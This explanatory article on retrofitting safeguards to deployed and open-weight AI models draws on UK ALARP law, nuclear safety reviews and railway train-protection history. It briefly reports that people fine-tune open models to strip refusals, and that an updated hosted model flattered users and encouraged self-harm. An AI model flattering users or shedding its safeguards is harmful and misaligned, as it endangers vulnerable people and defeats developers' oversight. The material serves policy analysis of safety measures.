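# Retrofitting new safeguards to deployed and open-weight AI models

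## What does it mean to retrofit a safeguard to an AI model?

Retrofitting a safeguard means adding it to an AI model that is already in use. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training the model to refuse to help with a weapon, a filter that blocks such requests before they reach the model, or a rule that bars certain customers. The word "retrofit" comes from engineering, where the owners of railways, factories and power stations have long had to decide whether to fit new safety devices to old equipment. AI developers face much the same decision, usually sooner after launch. By the time researchers find a new way to misuse a model or a better way to prevent misuse, many people may depend on the model as it is.

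The decision is hard for two reasons. Safety improvements cost money and can make a model less useful, so someone has to judge how much improvement is enough. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to copy, and can then improve their own version but not the copies.

### Weights, training and copies

The models behind chatbots and image generators consist mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers. A computer turns the user's request into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result into text or a picture. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer writing them by hand. During training, a computer runs the model on a large body of data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times.

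Pretraining is the longest stage of training a language model and covers trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to reverse those refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

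How a safeguard can be retrofitted depends a good deal on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or contracts for. Users send requests and receive answers over a network, and the weights never leave the developer's systems. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A downloaded copy needs no connection to the developer, who cannot see what its user asks or change how it responds. A developer may also host a model whose weights it has published.

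In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or fine-tune the model to decline certain requests. The main appeal of these safeguards for open-weight models is that every copy includes them. But further training can weaken or remove them. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make undoing them laborious. Adding this kind of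 safeguard after release also requires producing new weights, and people who have the old ones can keep using them.

Other safeguards are part of the software around the model. The most common is a classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. The developer of a hosted model can install, adjust or remove a classifier without changing the weights. Users may try to fool the classifier with their wording, but they cannot switch it off, because it runs on the developer's machines. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier alongside it, and many users may welcome that, but anyone running a private copy can easily disable the classifier.

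The rest are rules about who may use the model and for what, such as acceptable-use policies, identity checks, age limits and licence terms. On a hosted service, the developer can watch for breaches and close accounts. An open-weight model's licence may forbid the same conduct, but the developer generally cannot see what happens on other people's computers.

Developers of the most capable hosted models usually combine all of these. Casper and colleagues judge that none of them gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. A safeguard that stops careless or unskilled users still lowers the risk from open models. But the same safeguard can therefore be worth much less as a retrofit to an open-weight model than to a hosted one.

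### Upgrade, restrict or withdraw

When a better safeguard appears, the developer of a model in use can respond in three ways. It can upgrade the model by adding the safeguard through a new classifier or a new set of weights. It can restrict the model to fewer features, users or permitted uses. For instance, a developer worried about misuse in biology might give detailed answers in that field only to laboratories whose identity it has checked. Or it can withdraw the model and stop supplying it.

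The developer can also choose not to retrofit. Sometimes that is the right decision, because the new safeguard barely reduces the risk or blocks so many harmless requests that the loss to users outweighs the benefit. A legal or engineering standard for retrofits largely defines when the developer is justified in doing nothing.

Withdrawing a model ends further supply, while recalling it gets back the copies already supplied, or at least takes them out of service. The distinction hardly matters for a hosted model, because users lose access once the developer stops running it. It matters a great deal for an open-weight model. Taking down the download page makes the model harder to find, but Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

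### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a developed standard for how much protection is enough. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists usually talk about reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most workplaces in Great Britain, treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting.

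The meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner had died when part of an underground roadway gave way, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from the legal advice charity CASCAIDr.

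The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so an owner need not take every possible precaution. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused if they can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

This test differs from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits in two ways. First, the burden of proof lies on the duty-holder, the person or company that owes the duty. Second, HSE presumes, in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, that the duty-holder will adopt a measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150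 people is plainly not.

Most decisions don't involve a calculation. Inspectors normally compare what the duty-holder does with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that a regulator normally accepts as sufficient in a given kind of case. These need not be the best controls, and HSE warns its staff not to assume that a high standard is compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. Similarly, one AI laboratory's new classifier would not by itself set the standard for every other laboratory. If a technology is too new to have settled good practice, HSE expects duty-holders to follow what practice there is and then consider, from first principles, what more they could do.

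After a plant opens, duty-holders still have to review new methods of control from time to time, though HSE accepts that bringing older plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable.

### The test as an inequality

Where a calculation does help, the test fits on one line. The duty-holder must adopt a measure unless

**C > F × B**

Here C is the cost of the measure in money, time and trouble, B is the value of the risk it removes, and F is the disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than B the cost can be before the disproportion counts as gross. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from an association of pipeline operators, gives the same test as a ratio of costs to benefits. F is 1 in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so a measure fails if it costs more than it saves, whereas under ALARP F is greater than 1.

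Analysts usually estimate B by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by the harm it would do, expressed in money. The benefit of a retrofit builds up over the plant's remaining life. Suppose a retrofit halves the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the accident would do £400 million of harm, and the plant has ten years left. The retrofit removes £200,000 of expected harm a year, or £2 million over the ten years. If it costs £5 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. It also fails under ALARP with a factor of 2, because the ceiling is £4 million. With a factor of 10, the ceiling rises to £20 million and the owner must pay. If the plant will close in a year, even a factor of 10 gives a ceiling of only £2 million, and the owner does not have to pay.

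(A full analysis would also discount later years. HSE, in its principles for cost-benefit analysis, uses 3.5% a year for costs and an effective 1.5% for health and safety benefits, so future safety keeps more of its weight than future spending.)

The choice of F can therefore decide the outcome. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) dated October 2025, traces the commonly used values to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of about 2 where the risk to the public is low, around 10 where it is higher, and up to 3 for risks to workers. Regulators have used these values as rules of thumb ever since. HSE finds no authoritative guidance from the courts on how to judge gross disproportion, and it has no formula of its own. Neither regulator accepts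 a cost-benefit analysis alone as an ALARP argument.

ONR lets a duty-holder include lost profit in C, such as the income a power station loses while it is shut for the work, but only the extra loss that the measure causes. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, and small operators face the same standard as large ones. ONR also limits the duty to risks that the duty-holder can control or influence. That limit may matter more than the value of F for a developer whose weights are already on thousands of other people's machines.

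### A contested test, and a borrowed one

Some people dispute whether the word "gross" belongs in the test. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, *Baker v Quantum*, which described the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed replacing that test with one of what is "proportionate", given the level of risk. Nail welcomed the proposal but was not a neutral observer, because Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed essentially the same test.

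The UK government replied in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) by promising a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate" for nuclear employers, with the changes final before the end of 2026. The wider programme is behind schedule. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. A test of plain proportionality would probably lower F towards 1, and some retrofits that the traditional test demands would then no longer be required.

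The 1974 Act does not mention AI developers. But according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, its duties fall on all employers in Great Britain and cover all matters of health and safety, so they apply to an AI company with staff there. These duties are much more general than a rule about which safeguards a chatbot must have. Newer AI laws set their own duties, and whether any of them uses the ALARP wording is a separate question. Here, ALARP serves as a standard of comparison for AI models. It is useful because it puts the burden on whoever creates the risk, applies for as long as the risk lasts, and has been used for decades with equipment that was acceptable when new. Its weak point is B, because nobody has accident statistics for AI misuse that would let a developer fill in the figures with much confidence.

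Suppose researchers build a classifier that catches a newly discovered way of getting models to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer of a hosted model can switch it on overnight for every request, without users having to do anything. But if someone downloaded an open-weight model last year and runs it on a home computer, their requests never pass through the developer's servers, and the developer has no way to add the classifier to that copy. The developer can put the classifier on the download page and recommend it, and a conscientious user may install it, but a user who wants to make the pathogen will not.

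## How does UK safety law treat existing plant and new design?

British law requires both the owner of an existing plant and the designer of a new one to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The same duty can require different measures because the cost and benefit of a measure depend on when the owner fits it. A blast wall adds little to the cost of a plant if it is part of the original design. Adding the wall thirty years later may mean moving pipes and halting production for months, and it would protect people for fewer years.

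### Where the comparison starts

HSE explains the difference mainly in *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors. A new plant should conform to current good practice, and the designer must then ask what else is reasonably practicable. HSE suggests comparing the plans with the levels of safety that "best practice" designs have already achieved.

The owner of an existing plant compares its existing safeguards with current good practice and adds whatever is missing, so far as is reasonably practicable. This applies even if the plant met every standard in force when it opened. When a standards body tightens a code, the owner has to re-examine the plant to see whether it can meet the new version.

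An owner can therefore fall below good practice without changing the plant. HSE notes that good practice changes when new technology controls a risk better, when an existing control becomes cheaper, when people learn more about a hazard, or when they become less willing to accept the risk that older controls leave.

HSE leans towards upgrading even old plant. It does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would give, and an owner who prefers a different method must show that the risks are no greater. In its October 2025 guide to ALARP, ONR likewise expects owners of older nuclear facilities to compare them with good practice developed since they were built.

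The one relaxation for new plant applies when a company builds several reactors to the same design. The company can use each reactor as a template for the next, generally without reopening ALARP arguments it has already settled. ONR allows this if the overall nuclear risks are low, the timescales are reasonable and the company makes a suitable case. The company must still learn from building and running the earlier reactors, and may have to make changes as a result.

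### Partial measures

If an owner shows that a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, HSE still wants them to look for partial solutions and alternative measures that would reduce the risk. For example, if moving a control room away from a tank of explosive gas would cost too much, the owner might strengthen its walls or keep less gas in the tank. ONR tells its inspectors to check that duty-holders have considered such options. It also points out that engineers can sometimes install a simple measure quickly, for an early benefit, while they prepare a more complete one.

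Without this rule, an owner could price the most expensive upgrade, show that its cost was grossly disproportionate, and use that to justify doing nothing.

HSE also requires the weighing of risk against sacrifice to start from the current situation. The benefit of a retrofit is the risk it would remove given the plant's existing safeguards, so a plant with two good alarms gains less from another than a plant with none. In judging the sacrifice, an inspector must consider what it would take to fit the measure now, including the disruption, rather than what it would have taken at the design stage.

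### Withdrawn guidance on a continuing duty

HSE stated the continuing duty most plainly in two circulars, since withdrawn, on sites where a major accident could happen, such as chemical works and fuel depots. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, named after its Hazardous Installations Directorate, HSE told inspectors that duty-holders must keep their risks and the available safeguards under review as technology and knowledge change. In the same circular, HSE said that a measure could be good practice for every new plant and still not be reasonably practicable on an existing one, depending on the site, the level of risk and the cost.

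The other circular, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, covered the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations. It reduced the operator's task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE thought only a minority of operators could truthfully answer the first question by saying they could do nothing more short of closing the plant.

HSE has marked both circulars as withdrawn and has not named a replacement for either. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* links to a general page on ALARP. HSE (2025) was also reviewing its wider ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, and had moved the old versions to the National Archives. It did not intend to change the principles it uses to judge how much risk is tolerable.

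The circulars remain good evidence of how HSE read the law, though inspectors can no longer treat them as current instructions. The duty comes from the 1974 Act, so it doesn't depend on the circulars, and newer documents restate it. ONR describes the ALARP duty as ongoing and expects duty-holders to reduce risks further whenever that becomes reasonably practicable. *Ways of Working* (2025), which the UK government drew up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, calls the demonstration of ALARP "a continuous process". But operators of major-hazard sites have lost detailed guidance on how to apply the duty.

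### One measure on two plants

An illustrative calculation shows how widely the results of the same duty can differ. Suppose a measure would prevent 0.002 deaths a year, or one every 500 years on average, analysts value each death avoided at £2 million, and the disproportion factor F is 5. The £2 million is a round number; HSE's withdrawn COMAH circular gave about £1.65 million in 2008.

The measure is then worth £4,000 a year in deaths avoided, and the owner must be ready to spend up to five times that, which is £20,000 for each year the plant will run. The table uses assumed costs of £500,000 if the designer includes the measure from the start and £3 million if the owner retrofits it.

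| | New plant | Old plant |
|---|---|---|
| Years left to run | 40 | 5 |
| Expected deaths avoided | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Value of the benefit | £160,000 | £20,000 |
| Most the owner must spend (F = 5) | £800,000 | £100,000 |
| Cost of the measure | £500,000 | £3 million |
| Must the owner fit it? | Yes | No |

The owner of the old plant does not have to carry out the retrofit, because it costs £3 million, thirty times the ceiling. The price matters more here than the plant's age. At £20,000 a year, the plant would need another 150 years of service to justify that cost, so the owner would not have to pay it even if the plant had forty years left.

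With a cheaper retrofit, remaining life would decide the matter. If the work cost £300,000, an owner with five years left could refuse it and an owner with twenty years left could not, because the ceiling would then be £400,000. (Discounting future benefits at HSE's effective rate of 1.5% a year would lower the new plant's ceiling to about £600,000. It would hardly change the old plant's.)

F may also rise above 5, because regulators expect it to increase with risk. Old plants are often riskier than new ones, so their owners may have to use a higher F, which would partly offset the effect of the plants' shorter remaining life. Doubling F to 10 would raise the old plant's ceiling to £200,000.

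The owner must still look for a smaller improvement. Suppose a new alarm and a change in working procedures would achieve half the reduction in risk for £40,000. Half the benefit over five years would justify spending up to £50,000, so the owner has to adopt them. The old plant is then safer than it was but still less safe than the new one, and both owners have met the same duty.

The order in which an owner considers the options can distort these sums. Once the alarm is in place, the full retrofit has only half as much risk left to remove, so it looks like worse value. HSE told inspectors to assess competing options against the same baseline, which makes it harder for an owner to fit the cheaper option first and then use it to argue against the better one. Inspectors also had to subtract from a measure's cost whatever the owner gained from it, such as lower replacement costs.

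### When a short remaining life counts

Because a short remaining life lowers the ceiling so sharply, an owner has a reason to claim that the plant will soon close, so ONR limits the use of this argument. It may accept remaining life as a reason not to make an improvement if the end date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away. The time left should also be short compared with the plant's design life. Meanwhile, the owner has to monitor the facility carefully, update the ALARP demonstration with current data and standards, and keep the risk below the level that ONR regards as unacceptable.

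ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022) was more specific about what counted as a fixed shutdown date. An owner could guarantee the date in a letter to ONR, for example, and then argue that the plant would close before a measure could be installed. Without a guarantee, the owner had to assume at least ten more years of normal operation. In the worked example, that assumption alone would raise the old plant's ceiling from £100,000 to £200,000. ONR replaced this guide in June 2026, but its current ALARP guide contains the requirement for an irrevocable end date.

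An owner who keeps postponing a plant's closing date can avoid a retrofit that the law would have required if the true date had been known. Using the same figures, suppose the owner of the old plant extends its life by five years, four times in a row. Each time, the owner rejects a £300,000 retrofit because the ceiling for the next five years is only £100,000. Over the full twenty years the ceiling would have been £400,000, and the owner would have had to pay for the retrofit. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they leave workers and neighbours without the safeguard.

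ONR addresses a similar problem in the 2026 consultation draft of its safety assessment principles. It warns inspectors to be cautious when a duty-holder repeatedly extends a period of raised risk because it has not finished the work needed to return the risk to normal. A short duration can support a broader case for running at higher risk, but it cannot be the only justification. ONR also tends to reject the argument that dismantling old facilities should be delayed because future costs have a lower present value.

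### What the duty-holder can control or influence

The duty covers risks that are reasonably foreseeable and that the duty-holder can control or influence. Including influence widens the duty considerably. ONR counts risks that arise outside a site if the operator can do something to reduce them. For example, a power station operator can't stop the sea from rising in a storm, but it can build a wall or move its pumps to higher ground.

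The UK government wrote in the 2025 principles that compliance depends on the risk and sacrifice associated with the duty-holder's own business. If different companies own two neighbouring nuclear sites, the first therefore cannot reject a safety measure by adding the second's costs to its own. A legal entity can make a combined case only if it owns both sites. ONR can consider the effect on other sites when it decides what regulatory action to take, but that decision is separate from whether the operator has complied.

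A safety measure can move risk from one group to another. A chemical company might store a dangerous substance in drums instead of one large tank, which makes a disaster less likely for the neighbours but exposes the workers who change the drums. HSE told inspectors to subtract the added risk to the workers from the benefit to the neighbours, to the extent that the company controlled that risk. Installing a retrofit can also create this kind of risk.

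The calculation excludes the operator's ability to pay, as it does for new plant. ONR does accept that a shortage of means to carry out the work, or the need to put other safety work first, can sometimes count towards the "time" or "trouble" of a measure. These limits can affect when an upgrade happens, whereas accepting inability to pay would remove the obligation altogether.

### When the operator has to stop

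Some risks are unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce them and however soon the plant will close. HSE and ONR sort risks into three bands, which ONR sets out in its draft principles. A risk is unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, or a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. A risk below 1 in a million per year for either group is broadly acceptable. Risks between those limits are tolerable if the duty-holder keeps them ALARP.

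The regulator uses these bands to decide where to focus, but they do not replace the legal duty. A plant's risk can be unacceptable even after its operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and an operator whose plant poses very low risk can still break the law by leaving out a cheap improvement.

If ONR judges a facility's risk to be intolerable, it expects the operator to stop using the facility unless there is no safer alternative. The exception makes sense for a store of radioactive waste, which remains hazardous whether or not anybody is operating it. For most plant, stopping removes much of the danger, so the lack of an affordable upgrade does not justify continuing to run it.

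The 2026 draft is slightly more lenient towards old installations. It accepts that some may exceed the limit because they were built to lower standards or have deteriorated. Their operators may continue only if they demonstrate that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk further in the short term. ONR would also look for a clear plan to reduce the risk over a longer period, which should be as short as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the facility or restricting its operations.

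There is more disagreement about the lower limits. In March 2026 the UK government complained that ONR's guidance led regulators to impose costly safety upgrades with no health benefit. Its example was a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that the average person in the UK receives each year from all sources. ONR's October 2025 guide had treated the lower limits as an aim for new facilities where reasonably practicable. In the draft, ONR renames them "regulatory focus levels" and tells inspectors not to view them as targets or seek improvements below them. The government expected the revised guidance in December 2026.

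HSE takes a similar approach to enforcement. It may decide not to pursue an owner whose risks are already broadly acceptable if a further measure would reduce them only slightly. The law still requires the owner to take that measure if it is reasonably practicable.

### The ten-yearly safety review

A continuing duty is easy to neglect when it has no deadline. Nuclear operators have a timetable because Licence Condition 15, which is part of every nuclear site licence, requires them to review and reassess their safety cases periodically. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a facility is safe. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a single new guide to both safety cases and their review, replacing two older ones that ONR considered too complex and repetitive.

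The licence condition does not specify a ten-year interval between reviews. *Safety cases*, ONR's new guide for inspectors, says that a longer interval needs a robust justification and that ONR can direct an operator to carry out a review. A civil reactor normally has its first review within ten years of receiving fuel.

ONR explained the interval in its 2022 guide. Over about ten years, standards and scientific knowledge are likely to change, signs of ageing appear, small modifications accumulate, and experienced staff leave. These reasons would support a shorter interval for equipment that changes faster. ONR also accepts that operators may bring a review forward when standards change significantly or a component is wearing out.

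During a review, the operator checks whether the safety case still describes the plant accurately and compares the plant with current national and international standards. It examines the condition of equipment, the availability of spare parts, staffing, and incidents elsewhere in the world. It assesses at least the next ten years in detail, and the rest of the plant's life and its dismantling more broadly. The review produces a list of strengths and shortfalls, a programme of improvements, and a judgement on whether the plant is fit to operate until the next review.

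Safety cases for old equipment can be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, was lost over Afghanistan and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised safety cases that described older aircraft as designed and ignored the effects of age. Staff at the Nimrod's base had not known that its safety case existed. ONR reproduces these criticisms for its inspectors and expects an operator's review to assess the plant in its actual condition, with help from the people who run it.

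Operators can do some of the review work before the tenth year. ONR gives inspectors an example of a tiered system, with short reviews annually or at planned shutdowns, a full review every ten years, and an exceptional review after an incident. An operator can also examine different topics on a rolling schedule. This spreads the work and helps find problems sooner, but the operator still has to bring the results together every ten years to judge the plant as a whole.

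Once a review finds a shortfall, the operator needs temporary measures to keep the plant safe and a programme for lasting improvements. Under ONR's 2022 guide, operators normally submitted the review a year before ONR was due to decide whether it was adequate, and were meant to finish the improvements by the decision date. If that was not reasonably practicable, they had another two years, and needed a strong case to take longer. The 2026 guide calls for a "justified, timely and risk-informed programme" that puts the most valuable work first without holding up obvious improvements. If the operator finds a major shortfall that compromises safety, it must act at once, even if the review is unfinished.

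If an operator cannot show that the plant will be safe for another ten years, ONR requires an adequate safety case for the time being and a strategy for reaching the necessary shutdown date safely. The operator must consider engineering improvements, better procedures and limits on how it runs the plant, and must plan for any hazards that remain after the plant closes.

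## What happened when railways, reactors and power stations faced retrofit rules?

British Rail applied the "reasonably practicable" test to a device that stops trains from passing red signals, and rejected it as too expensive. A few years later the government required a simpler device by law. The US nuclear regulator normally has to justify a retrofit before ordering one. American air-pollution law exempted many old power stations from the standards for new ones, which gave their owners a reason to keep them running.

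### Automatic train protection

Train drivers occasionally pass a red signal, which is called a signal passed at danger (SPAD). Automatic train protection (ATP) monitors a train's speed throughout its journey and brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time. Anthony Hidden's inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash recommended ATP for the whole network, after pilot schemes on the Great Western and Chiltern lines, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, a summary of a later inquiry.

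By 1994 the pilot schemes had shown that Automatic Train Protection (ATP) worked but was poor value for money. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) estimates that ATP would have cost £482 million and brought £57 million of safety benefits over 20 years. It was expensive to add to existing signals and trains, and drivers already obeyed signals so reliably that there were few accidents left to prevent.

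In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the costs of fitting automatic train protection (ATP) everywhere "far outweigh the benefits". The accidents it would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. But he also accepted advice that new high-speed lines should have ATP as standard and that it should be considered for major resignalling projects (Hansard, 1995).

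In September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Railway Gazette reported that the express had ATP from the pilot scheme, but neither it nor the older warning system was switched on. The crash gave the railway the incentive to bring the pilot equipment into full use.

### A cheaper system with a deadline

Railtrack, which took over the tracks when the government privatised British Rail, had meanwhile developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It checks trains only at selected places on the track, where equipment is installed. A "train stop" at a signal brakes any train that passes the signal at red, and a "speed trap" before the signal brakes any train that is approaching too fast.

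The government had already laid the Railway Safety Regulations before Parliament in August 1999, two months before 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove when another train passed a red signal. That second crash sped up the work.

They required ATP wherever it was reasonably practicable and a system such as TPWS everywhere else. According to HSE's *Train protection systems and Mark I rolling stock*, the companies needed HSE's approval for an installation programme by 30 January 2000 and had to finish by 1 January 2004.

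The Regulations also banned Mark 1 carriages, most of which dated from the 1960s and 1970s. These had a weak body on a strong steel frame, so in a collision one carriage's frame could ride over the next and cut into its passenger compartment. Operators had until 1 January 2003 to withdraw the carriages or give them new bodies, with two more years if they fitted devices that locked the frames together in a crash.

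The railway finished installing TPWS in 2003 and replacing Mark 1 stock in 2005, according to the *Overview of health and safety performance on Britain's railways in 2014-15* by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates railway safety. ORR can still exempt Mark 1 carriages, for instance on heritage excursions, if the operator shows that they are sufficiently crashworthy.

In 1999 the government estimated that TPWS would cost £130 million to £155 million, but by November 2000 the industry expected it to cost about £330 million, as a minister reported in Hansard (2000). One likely reason for the increase is that the system grew. Engineers originally planned to equip about 20% of signals but eventually equipped about 42%, or around 13,000, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015).

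### Would the ALARP test have required it?

Evans compares the two British systems with Positive Train Control, the American version of ATP. Each column covers 20 years.

| | ATP, Britain | TPWS, Britain | Positive Train Control, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
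| Benefit for each £1 or $1 spent | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Required across the network? | No | Yes, at selected signals and other places | Yes |

TPWS looks more expensive than ATP here only because the estimates use different methods. Evans discounted ATP's future costs and benefits at 8% a year but did not discount those of TPWS. Evans also thinks the 1994 estimate for ATP was too low. In 2000 the industry estimated that ATP would cost about £2 billion, six times as much as TPWS.

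All three systems fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. ATP cost about 8.5 times its benefits and TPWS about 5.6 times, so under ALARP a disproportion factor of 2 would have excused the railway from fitting either, while a factor of 10 would have required both. If the damage and disruption prevented are subtracted from the cost instead of counted as benefits, the ratios rise to 18 for ATP and about 8.6 for TPWS, and a factor of 10 would require only TPWS.

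The Regulations made TPWS compulsory whether or not it was reasonably practicable, so the railway never had to settle this question for TPWS. According to Hansard (2002), the government's impact assessment had valued each death prevented at £2.65 million, roughly twice the figure Evans used. In the United States, Congress required Positive Train Control in 2008 after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, even though the expected safety benefit was five cents for each dollar spent.

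Evans sees little reason to keep gross disproportion in the test. When *Edwards* was decided in 1949, nobody had put a formal value on preventing a death, and the miner's widow had received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. A large multiplier made up for such low figures. By 2009 the official value of preventing a death was £1.59 million, so on this view the multiplier counts much of the benefit twice. The railway regulator answered that Parliament would have chosen different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test.

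### What TPWS achieved

The number of SPADs is a poor measure of how well TPWS works, because the equipment often stops a train just after it has passed the signal. The count was also falling before the system was complete, from 905 in 1993–94 (Hansard, 1995) to 662 in 1998–99 and 475 in 2000–01 (Hansard, 2001). RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, counted 277 in 2009/10, the lowest total for any financial year up to then (*Annual Safety Performance Report 2009/10*, 2010), and 306 in 2024/25.

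The risk from SPADs, which also depends on how far trains overrun and what they might hit, fell much more. ORR's *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy* puts the reduction at 90% for TPWS and other measures together. The Train Protection Strategy Group attributes the fall to TPWS, the removal of Mark 1 stock and a wider industry campaign on SPADs. For TPWS alone, RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) gives a 60% reduction in the combined risk from SPADs, speeding and collisions with buffers.

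Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, found that 2019 was the twelfth year in a row without a fatal train collision, derailment or overrun.

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was supposed to be temporary. In 2001 a public inquiry expected a European system with full automatic train protection to replace it within about ten years. In 2024 the rail safety body RSSB expected the replacement to take at least 30 years and noted that the plan was not fully funded.

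The success of TPWS, the cheaper retrofit, had weakened the safety case for full ATP. In 2015 the Train Protection Strategy Group estimated that removing all the remaining risk that TPWS could influence would be worth about £2.4 million a year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, that would justify spending only £24 million a year, and it would take more than 80 years at that rate to cover the cost of a £2 billion system. Evans concludes that the case for full ATP in Britain now depends almost entirely on other benefits, such as running more trains on the same track.

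### The US backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it "backfitting" when it imposes a new or changed requirement, or a new staff interpretation of an old requirement, on an existing reactor. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.109, limits the NRC's power to do this.

US federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, normally require the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to carry out a systematic, documented analysis before ordering a backfit. The NRC can order it only if the analysis shows that the backfit would substantially increase overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

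The NRC does not have to show that a backfit's safety gain is substantial and worth the cost if the backfit is needed to make a plant comply with an existing requirement or to ensure "adequate protection", the basic level of safety that US law demands of every reactor. According to NRC guidance, the agency instead documents the purpose of the backfit and why the exception applies. An operator therefore cannot use expense to avoid providing adequate protection. The British limit for unacceptable risk sets a similar minimum.

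Above that floor, the regulator bears the burden of proof in the US, while the operator bears it in Britain. With a disproportion factor of 10, a British operator would have to install the £5 million retrofit from the first section, which prevented £2 million of expected harm. An American operator could wait for an order, and the NRC would struggle to show that the benefit justified the cost. The NRC might also be unable to require a cheap alarm if the improvement was worthwhile but too small to count as substantial.

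The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody can estimate a retrofit's benefit with confidence, the plant tends to stay as it is under the American rule, while a British operator must still act unless it can make a convincing case against doing so. AI developers lack accident statistics, so the choice between these rules could matter more for them than the choice of disproportion factor.

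The American approach does have advantages. The NRC says formal review brings discipline and predictability, and makes the best use of its own and operators' resources. Without a check like this, staff could keep adding requirements that are individually reasonable but divert money and attention from more serious risks.

### Stricter rules for new power stations

The US Clean Air Act went further in protecting existing plants. Its New Source Review programme, which dates from the 1970s, required companies building large new sources of pollution to match the best available emissions controls. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners made a major modification that increased emissions. Legislators presumably expected the air to improve as cleaner plants replaced old ones.

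In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) explains why strict rules for new machines can delay the closure of old ones. An owner keeps a machine until maintaining it for a year costs as much as it brings in after other running costs. Strict rules make new machines more expensive, so companies build fewer. Output becomes scarcer, and its price rises until a new machine is profitable again. Owners of old machines also receive the higher price, without paying for the new controls.

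Suppose an old plant earns £10 million a year before maintenance, and maintenance costs start at zero and rise by £500,000 every year. The owner would close the plant after 20 years. If the rules for new plants raise its earnings to £12 million a year, the owner would run it for 24 years.

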